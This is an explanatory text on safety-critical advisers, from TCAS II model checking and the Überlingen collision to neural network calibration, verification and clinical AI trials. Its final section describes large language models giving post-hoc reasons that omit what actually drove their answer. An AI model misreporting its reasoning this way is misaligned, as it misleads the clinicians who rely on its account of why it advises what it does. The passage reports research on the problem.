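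The simple formula fails when aircraft approach each other slowly. One airliner gradually overtaking another can get very close while tau stays high, and two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude have no vertical closing speed. TCAS II therefore also has fixed distance limits, which at cruising altitude are 1.1 nautical miles and 700 feet for the more serious kind of alert.

That alert is the resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre such as "climb, climb". A traffic advisory usually comes first to help the pilot find the other aircraft and prepare. In slides from a 2024 presentation, the FAA instructs pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, they fall to 40 and 25 seconds. Longer warnings would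 give more protection but cause more unnecessary alarms, the same trade-off a hospital makes when it sets a sepsis threshold.

To choose a manoeuvre, the software projects the other aircraft's path and compares the results of climbing and descending. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction gives enough separation. Then it selects the mildest advisory that gives enough separation. If the other aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, TCAS II can strengthen the advisory or reverse it.

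Two aircraft that both climb to avoid each other can still collide, so their TCAS units coordinate. The first unit to select "climb" sends the other a message that restricts it to downward advisories. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, and the one with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice.

According to the FAA, safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces critical near-collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The protection depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as its designers assumed.

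### A specification that pilots could read

By 1990 the official description of TCAS II was a mixture of English and pseudocode, and the FAA found it hard to certify the software without proper requirements. A committee from industry and government began writing requirements in English. Meanwhile, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues built a state-machine model as an experiment, described in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1992; journal version 1994). The committee abandoned its own specification and adopted their model as the official one.

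A single flat table would be impractical for such a system, so their language lets states contain other states and lets several parts of the machine run at the same time. It also replaces long logical formulas with small tables. Each row names a fact, each column gives a combination of true and false values for those facts, and the condition holds if any column matches the actual values.

The model covers more than the software. It includes the states the computer assigns to nearby aircraft, its own equipment and ground radar, and it allows for the difference between measured and true altitude. Leveson and colleagues also treat the pilot as a component of the system, one that may carry out the advice late or not at all.

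Pilots, airline representatives and manufacturers reviewed drafts, and Leveson and colleagues report that aviation experts who knew little or nothing about software found errors in the model. A computer can check whether a specification is consistent, but someone who knows flying has to judge whether it describes the right behaviour.

### Searching every reachable state

Model checking is an automatic search through every state a system can reach for any that violates a stated requirement. Suppose two aircraft each carry the three-state adviser. The state of the pair is one of nine combinations, such as (Clear, Traffic alert). The engineer forbids (Climb, Climb), since two aircraft that climb together may still collide.

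The model checker starts at (Clear, Clear) and tries every pair of readings. It records each new combination of states it reaches, repeats the process from there, and stops when it finds no new ones. Here it reaches (Climb, Climb) in one step, when both machines read "urgent". It then prints the path that led there, called a counterexample, so the engineer can see how the design fails.

Even with the obvious repair, which is to add a Descend state and a coordination message as in TCAS II, the search would show that both machines can still select "climb" at the same instant, before either message arrives. Much of the value of model checking comes from having to define requirements precisely. Here, the engineer has to decide whether the brief overlap is acceptable and, if so, forbid only a conflict that continues after the messages arrive.

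If the search ends without finding a forbidden state, it proves that the model can't reach one. Testing can't provide such a proof, because a thousand successful test flights don't rule out a failure on the next one.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. A system of k components with 10 states each can have up to 10^k combined states, or 10 billion for ten components. A computer checking a million states per second would get through all 10 billion in under three hours, but with twenty components it would need about three million years.

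Engineers call this state explosion, and they have ways to reduce it. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of an alarm that depends on altitude. Altitude could take 20,000 values, but the alarm's rules only compare it with a few limits, so five values are enough. Symbolic model checking goes further by handling whole sets of states at once. A condition such as "altitude below 1,000 feet and alarm off" can represent thousands of states, and the program works on the condition without listing them. By 1998, engineers had analysed hardware with more than 10^20 states this way. The complexity of the conditions then limits the analysis, as *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues) explains, and some systems have no compact description.

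Chan and colleagues applied the method to a significant part of the TCAS II specification. The checker could not handle some of the arithmetic, such as multiplying and dividing changing quantities, so they let the results of those calculations take any value. The model then includes everything the real system could do and more, so if the model cannot reach a forbidden state, neither can the real system. However, some counterexamples may be impossible in practice, so an engineer has to examine each one.

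They analysed several properties, including some critical to safety. However, they worked from preliminary versions of the specification, mainly one from March 1993, and did not know whether their findings applied to later versions. Their study is stronger evidence that the method can handle software of this size than that the software used in flight was safe.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the model, and the program in the aircraft may differ from it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, where Chan and colleagues worked, say that their method was not intended to show that code matches its specification, which requires other tools.

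The specification can also be wrong. A model checker will prove that the toy adviser always recommends a climb when the reading is urgent, even if the aircraft is too heavy to climb any higher. Someone has to think of that case and add it to the specification. TCAS II can rule out climb advisories when the aircraft lacks the performance to climb.

A correct specification does not protect against wrong or missing data. TCAS II relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so a faulty altimeter can lead to a harmful advisory. If the other aircraft's transponder does not report altitude, the pilot gets traffic advisories but no recommended manoeuvre. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

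The hardest failures to foresee occur in situations for which the designers provided no suitable state or transition. Like the Leeds program when given a disease that was not on its list, the machine treats such a situation as one it was designed to handle, and in 2002 this contributed to a collision.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people were on crossing paths near Lake Constance, both at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what followed.

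A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was working at two stations with two radio frequencies and also guiding a delayed Airbus. He noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he instructed the Tupolev to descend quickly.

| Time before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
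| 50 seconds | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 seconds | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS: "descend"; the captain complies | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot has just begun to descend |
| 29 seconds | | Controller repeats the instruction; the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 seconds | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew complies | Still descending |
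| 8 seconds | Still descending | TCAS: "increase climb"; still descending |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot objected again when the second advisory came, but nobody acted on his objection. The controller had also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, but it was approaching from the left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

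Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that both TCAS units had worked as designed. If both crews had followed their first advisories accurately, the aircraft would have passed safely.

The Tupolev crew had two sources of advice and no clear rule for choosing between them, so their choice looks worse in hindsight than it did in the cockpit. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. But TCAS advice comes in pairs, so "climb" in one cockpit very likely means "descend" in the other, and a pilot who rejects the advice also undermines the manoeuvre the other pilot is flying. The controller did not know about either advisory. The Boeing crew reported theirs by radio, but he missed the report because other transmissions overlapped with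 it.

The software also had a weakness. Once both aircraft were descending, the Boeing's best escape was to climb, but its TCAS kept recommending a faster descent. Engineers had developed a change for such cases before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that with this change, TCAS would have reversed its advice to the Boeing, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the crew had responded.

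In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow resolution advisories even against a controller's instructions, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a flight company's blog, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, gave the advisories precedence in November 2003. American controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew reports that it is following one. The standard for TCAS II version 7.1, software that recognises this kind of vertical chase and can reverse the advisory, was not approved until June 2008.

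Version 7.1 also replaced the phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The FAA reports that pilots had occasionally responded to the old phrase by climbing or descending faster, although it always meant they should reduce their vertical speed. No proof about the transition table would have revealed this misreading, because the machine was in the right state and issued the specified output.

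The new rule did not end the problem. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had at first followed its TCAS advisories but then obeyed the controller, according to a news summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013).

### When the operator misjudges the state

A person can predict what a machine will do only if she knows which state it is in. Mode confusion is believing the machine is in one state when it is in another. For example, the Zurich controller's radar normally displayed a visual warning up to two minutes before two aircraft were due to pass too close. That night, technicians had switched the radar to a fallback mode that lacked this warning. The controller didn't know the warning was missing, and nothing on the screen indicated it.

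An empty screen therefore meant in normal mode that the computer had found no conflict, but in fallback mode the computer could not have displayed one. In Karlsruhe, where a similar system was working, controllers got a warning about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians had disconnected the direct lines. Zurich's separate sound alarm went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

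TCAS II can be misread in a similar way. A pilot can set it to give traffic advisories only, and it automatically stops giving resolution advisories close to the ground. It is also silent while a terrain or windshear warning is sounding. A pilot who hears no instruction to climb needs to know whether TCAS has detected no threat or is in a mode that can't issue the instruction.

Displaying the current mode helps, and the BFU recommended that controllers' workstations indicate when the conflict warning is unavailable. Model checking can also help. An analyst models the operator's beliefs about the machine as a second, simpler state machine, runs it alongside the real one, and searches for any point where the two disagree. In the Zurich case, the analyst would find that the switch to fallback changes the real machine but not the operator's version. The method only works if the analyst has described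 the operator's beliefs correctly, which usually requires interviewing and observing operators.

### Clinical protocols

Many medical protocols are already close to state machines. A semi-automatic defibrillator is a simple state machine that advises a bystander. It starts by analysing the heart rhythm. If a shock could help, it moves to a state where it advises one, and the bystander presses the button. If not, it moves to a state for chest compressions. After about two minutes of compressions, it returns to analysing.

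An engineer could easily prove that an automated external defibrillator controlled by a finite state machine never advises a shock without first analysing the heart rhythm. But the device has no sensor to detect whether anyone is touching the patient when the bystander presses the button, so she couldn't prove that nobody is. The designers rely on a spoken instruction to stand clear.

Hospital protocols can take the same form. Under the sepsis guidelines described earlier, a patient with possible sepsis but no shock would be in an "investigate" state. Signs of shock would move the patient to "treat now", and a convincing alternative diagnosis would move the patient to "monitor". A full table would also need an entry for when three hours pass without laboratory results. An author may leave that case to the reader in a written guideline, but a transition table would show it as a blank entry.

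Combined machines can also conflict when a patient has two illnesses. One protocol may call for fluids to treat sepsis while another restricts fluids because of heart failure, and each can be sound by itself. A search of the combined states would find the conflict, much as it found two aircraft both climbing, but a doctor would have to decide which illness should take priority.

### ACAS X and the computed table

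Each time engineers found a weakness in TCAS II, they added or changed rules by hand, and the logic became harder to revise. ACAS X is a family of successors developed for the FAA with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation in advance.

A situation here is a combination of the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory already in force. The engineers assign a very high cost to a collision and much smaller costs to an alert, a stronger advisory or a reversal. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, calculating for each situation s

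J(s) = minimum over advisories a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advisory a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from situation s onward. The computer stores the results in a large table, which the aircraft's software looks up in flight. Since measurements are imperfect, the software can weigh several situations that fit the data instead of assuming one.

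The advice depends partly on the penalties engineers assign to collisions and alerts. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 20. If silence carries a 0.5% risk of collision, its expected penalty is 50. If "climb" cuts the risk to 0.1%, its expected penalty is 30, with 10 for the remaining risk and 20 for the alert, so the table recommends climbing. If the engineers had set the alert penalty at 60, the expected penalty for "climb" would be 70 and the table would recommend silence.

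This makes the system easier to revise, because engineers can change a cost or a probability and recompute the table, but harder to review. A pilot could read the conditions in Leveson's specification and object to one, but a table with millions of entries contains no reasons for its advice. The designers' mistakes are now more likely to be in the costs and the model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and those mistakes will carry through to the table's advice. Engineers therefore still need to simulate large numbers of encounters and check the table for dangerous sequences of advice.

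The American standards body RTCA published a standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu, for larger drones, in 2020. Airliners have been slow to switch from TCAS II, which remains the established system. The table for ACAS Xu is so large that researchers have trained neural networks to use in its place.

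## How does a neural network reach its advice, and what does its confidence mean?

The lookup table for ACAS Xu, the collision adviser for larger drones, takes up more than 2 gigabytes. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues in *Reluplex* (2017), 45 small neural networks trained to imitate it need less than 3 megabytes. An engineer can read the advice for a given situation directly from the table, but not from the networks, because they contain only weights and no single weight is a piece of advice.

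### From pixels to a diagnosis

During some lung operations, the surgeon sends a piece of tissue to a pathologist, who freezes it, examines a thin slice and reports within about 15 to 20 minutes whether it is malignant. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PulmoFoundation, a network that gives a second opinion on these slides in about 84 seconds. A digital slide can be more than 100,000 pixels across, so the software first cuts it into small patches.

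A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up:

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b.

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. In the first layer the inputs are the pixels' colour values, and in later layers they are the outputs of earlier units. The unit then applies a non-linear function to z. The simplest common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into 0.

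Suppose one earlier unit outputs 1 when cell nuclei are enlarged, and another outputs 1 when they are crowded. A ReLU unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1 outputs 1 if both signs are present and 0 otherwise. A plain weighted sum can't do this, because crowding would add the same amount whether or not the nuclei were enlarged. Stacking more sums doesn't help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The non-linear step lets later layers respond to combinations. In a real network, though, few units correspond to a feature a pathologist could name.

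PulmoFoundation's units are more elaborate than these, but they also combine weighted sums with non-linear functions. The model reduces each patch to 1,280 numbers, and a final stage combines the numbers from all the patches into a score for the whole slide.

### Training on labelled cases

A training program sets the weights by running the network on a slide whose diagnosis is known, measuring the error, and changing every weight slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error, or loss, is −ln(p), where p is the score the network gave to the correct answer. If a malignant slide gets a score of 0.3 for "malignant", the loss is 1.20, and if it gets 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

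For a weight in the last layer, the change is

new w = w + r(y − p)x.

Here p is the score for "malignant", y is 1 for a malignant slide and 0 for a benign one, x is the input that the weight multiplies, and r is a small step size. If p = 0.3, x = 2 and r = 0.1, a malignant slide raises the weight by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × 2 = 0.14. Backpropagation calculates the corresponding changes for earlier layers. The program repeats this many times over the training slides.

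Labelled slides are expensive because a pathologist has to diagnose each one. Guo and colleagues therefore started from Virchow2, an existing network with 632 million weights that its developers had trained on 3.1 million slides of many cancers. They adapted it to lung tissue using 88 million unlabelled patches, training it to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same patch. They then used labelled cases to train the part that answers each diagnostic question.

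### Why a score of 0.98 need not mean 98%

The network's final sum z can be any number. For a yes-or-no question, the software converts it with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and 4 into 0.98. With several possible diagnoses, it raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by the total, a formula called softmax. The results are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. But the formula would do the same to any set of numbers, and no step in it checks how often the network is right.

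Training can also push the scores too high. Once a network classifies nearly all its training slides correctly, it can still reduce the loss by making its outputs more extreme. Raising z from 2 to 4 on a correctly classified slide doesn't change the diagnosis, but it cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The network makes more mistakes on new slides, so the extreme scores are no longer justified. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had got worse even as networks made fewer classification errors.

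To measure calibration, an analyst groups held-out cases by the network's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of cases the network got right. Suppose a network classifies 200 slides. On 120 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but it is right on 85%. On the other 80, its average confidence is 70%, and it is right on 65%. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

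The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by one constant, T, before converting it to a confidence score. With T = 2, an output of 4 becomes 2, and a score of 0.98 falls to 0.88. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of held-out cases most likely. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) instead sets T so that average confidence on held-out cases equals the share of correct answers. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

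Adjusting every score with the same constant, T, can leave confidence wrong for particular kinds of cases. Among slides scored at 80%, the network might be right on 95% of common tumours and on far fewer rare ones, yet the average could still be 80%. The correction also depends on the cases used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier research in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift.

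### Conformal prediction

Some systems give the doctor a short list of diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a percentage. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, builds the list so that it contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled slides that were not used in training. For each one, the software computes a "miss", which is 1 minus the score the network gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts the misses from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 0.80, as the threshold. For a new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.20. If the network gives 0.70 to adenocarcinoma, 0.25 to squamous cell carcinoma, 0.03 to small cell carcinoma and 0.02 to other cancers, the pathologist sees the first two. In general, with n held-out cases and a permitted error rate of α,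 the threshold is the miss in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated. But a poor network produces longer lists, and a list of every diagnosis is useless even though it always includes the correct one.

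The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients have a common cancer, and the list contains the right answer for 95% of them. The other ten have a rare cancer, and the list contains the right answer for only 45% of them. Overall coverage is still 90%. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each diagnosis if it has enough cases of each, but no method can guarantee 90% for every patient without further assumptions. The figure is also an average over possible sets of held-out slides. With only 99 slides, a hospital could easily end up with true coverage of 87% or 93%.

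The proof does not hold under distribution shift. If a new scanner produces paler images and the misses grow, the new patient's miss is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Coverage may then fall well below 90%, even though the lists may look the same.

A confidence cut-off must be tested on different cases from those used to set it. Guo and colleagues proposed letting confident "malignant" predictions skip a second pathologist's review, provided at least 99% of those predictions were correct. They report that 83% of frozen-section cases would have qualified, with 99.1% of the predictions correct. But they chose the lowest cut-off that met the 99% target on those same patients, so this result was guaranteed to meet it. They rightly present these cut-offs as candidates for future testing.

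### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network uses whatever in the training images predicts the label, including features unrelated to the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health.

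The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A network could identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates by selecting which images to train on. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the difference between hospitals. Neither a calibration check nor a conformal threshold based on the original two hospitals would have revealed the problem, because the shortcut worked there.

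PulmoFoundation had a milder problem when it predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.975 on stored cases from the developers' hospital but 0.849 on later patients there. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none, often when the tumour looked aggressive. Guo and colleagues think the network responded to signs of aggressiveness that do not always mean the cancer has spread. Unlike a metal marker, those signs are medically relevant, so a pathologist shown this reason for a prediction might well have found it convincing.

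### Proving things about ACAS Xu

Engineers can prove how some networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, behave over a whole range of inputs, rather than only testing them. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. There are 45 networks because each covers a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

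Katz and colleagues wrote requirements such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close and directly ahead", and their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that violates them. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs 0. Once that choice is fixed for every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It starts with a trial solution that may violate some ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit repeatedly fails to stay repaired. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

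| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never rated worst | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
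| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | The 1 network tested ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

The developers decided that the requirement behind the 35 failures was too strict, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. All the networks were prototypes. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in their arithmetic left a small gap in the proofs.

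Verification has become much faster since then. Some of the original ACAS Xu questions took days. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), competing programs had 116 seconds for each. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by proof or counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. The largest was an image classifier, and the overall total does not show how many of the 18 questions about it ended in a proof. The evidence is firmer for somewhat smaller networks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports proofs for image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin,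 2026) identifies graphics processor memory as the practical limit. The network underlying PulmoFoundation is about twenty times as large as the classifier with 31.6 million weights.

Nobody can define cancer in terms of pixels the way an engineer can define "directly ahead" in terms of distance and angle. This is the main difficulty with verifying networks that read medical images, and more memory would not solve it. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore establish only that tiny changes in brightness can't alter the network's answer for a particular image, even though that answer may be wrong. Even this is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained specifically to be verifiable. It classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove the correct answer stable for only 66.0%.

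### Two trials with human readers

When nobody can formally specify the right answer, the best evidence comes from trials on patients or real cases. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women having screening mammograms to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

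The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
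| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse by 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The reported rates imply that most of this gain came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms, but the gain also held for invasive cancers alone. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

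At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing one of two readers for most women. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught or how many cancers they missed despite the software's help.

In the lung-pathology trial, eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with PulmoFoundation's predictions and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of them started with the predictions. Accuracy was 83.2% without the predictions and 91.7% with them. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the four senior ones gained 4.4.

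The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted observations. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of these and the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the model can't have led them away from a correct answer. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. Those 12 are a tiny share of all observations, but they are at least three in ten of the occasions when a pathologist was right alone and the model was wrong, of which there were at most 39. Some of the 12 may reflect inconsistency between two readings weeks apart.

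The pathologists also corrected the model much less often than they gave a wrong diagnosis when the displayed one was right, which by calculation happened about 350 times. The model was right in 97.7% of the observations, so always copying it would have beaten the assisted pathologists by about six percentage points. This doesn't justify removing them, because the trial covered four narrow questions at one hospital and the model's developers ran it. In practice, a pathologist also has to notice when a slide is unsuitable or shows something outside the model's list of answers.

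### Should a high-stakes adviser be interpretable?

Guo and colleagues provide heat maps of the areas that most influenced PulmoFoundation's prediction. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of this kind. She thinks designers should instead build models whose actual workings people can follow, such as short rule lists or scoring systems with a few whole-number points.

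Rudin's central objection is that an explanation added afterwards can't be fully faithful to the model. If it always matched the model, the hospital could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which. A heat map also shows only which areas of the image influenced the network's output, not how the network interpreted the tissue there. Rudin disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for data such as ages, diagnoses and laboratory values. When many models fit such data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple. She suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

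In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should judge software as it judges drugs, by evidence that it helps. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, but they had evidence that both drugs helped. London also argues that insisting on interpretability could lead to more deaths if the interpretable model is less accurate.

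London's reply is persuasive for images. Nobody has written a short list of rules that reads mammograms as well as a trained network, although Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. Rudin's position is stronger for a sepsis score based on laboratory values and vital signs, and a hospital could reasonably ask the supplier to show that a simpler model does worse.

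London's argument also depends on measuring the right kind of accuracy. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The neural network had probably picked up the same pattern, and the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients. Its predictions could have been accurate on every past record and still have led doctors to send home the patients who most needed care. Someone reading the rule could see this danger, but testing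 on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed it.

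## What changes when the adviser is a large language model?

The advisers in the earlier sections answer only the questions their designers chose. The Epic model scores the risk of sepsis, TCAS II recommends a climb or a descent, and PulmoFoundation picks a diagnosis from a fixed list. A doctor can ask a large language model about any problem in any patient and get a reply in prose. Such models are already used in ordinary care. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes AI systems that draft clinicians' notes, route patients' messages and answer patients directly as chatbots.

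A general adviser is attractive because single-purpose ones cover so little of medicine. In an opinion article, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of the field. The estimate depends heavily on how finely diseases and patients are divided, but the gap is clearly large. However, nobody can state a sensitivity and specificity for an adviser that answers any question, the way a hospital can for a sepsis alert.

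### How the model writes an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The network takes the text so far as input, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

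Suppose a doctor describes a breathless patient to a model, and its answer begins "The most likely diagnosis is". The next token might be the start of "pulmonary embolism" with a probability of 55%, "pneumonia" with 35% and "asthma" with 10% (these numbers are invented). If she asks ten times, she should expect "pneumonia" three or four times. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the same constant T that recalibrates a classifier. With T = 0.1, the software in effect raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of embolism to about 99%, so the doctor gets nearly the same answer every time, but that answer is no more likely to be right. The original 55% is the probability of a word in a text, which depends on phrasing as well as on medicine, and not the patient's chance of having an embolism.

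Anything a doctor types to a language model can affect its answer, whereas a sepsis model reads the same fields for every patient, so she can't change its score by rewording a question. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites studies in which models changed their judgements when the options were reordered or a decoy was added. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites others in which clinically irrelevant details of a patient's background changed the advice for otherwise equivalent patients.

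Vardi and Sedoc propose a test for recommendations whose correctness nobody can check. Given a choice between two options, their software first repeats the question, then rewords it or swaps the options, then adds plausible details, and finally moves to related situations. If the preference flips under repetition or rewording, the recommendation has no support even for the question the user asked. If it flips only when the software adds a detail, such as kidney disease, a doctor should find out about that detail before acting. In a set of 100 choices, people tended to agree more about recommendations that passed more stages of the test. The test measures only stability, so a model can pass it while recommending the wrong drug every time. The model's stated confidence can't replace the test, because a model may express high confidence and still reverse its advice when the question is reworded.

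When asked how it had reached a conclusion, MYCIN listed the rules it had used. A language model will also give reasons, but it generates them token by token, like the rest of its answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research showing that such reasoning can justify an answer after the fact while leaving out the information that led to it. For example, a model that favours whichever treatment the doctor lists first may cite only the patient's kidney function as its reason.

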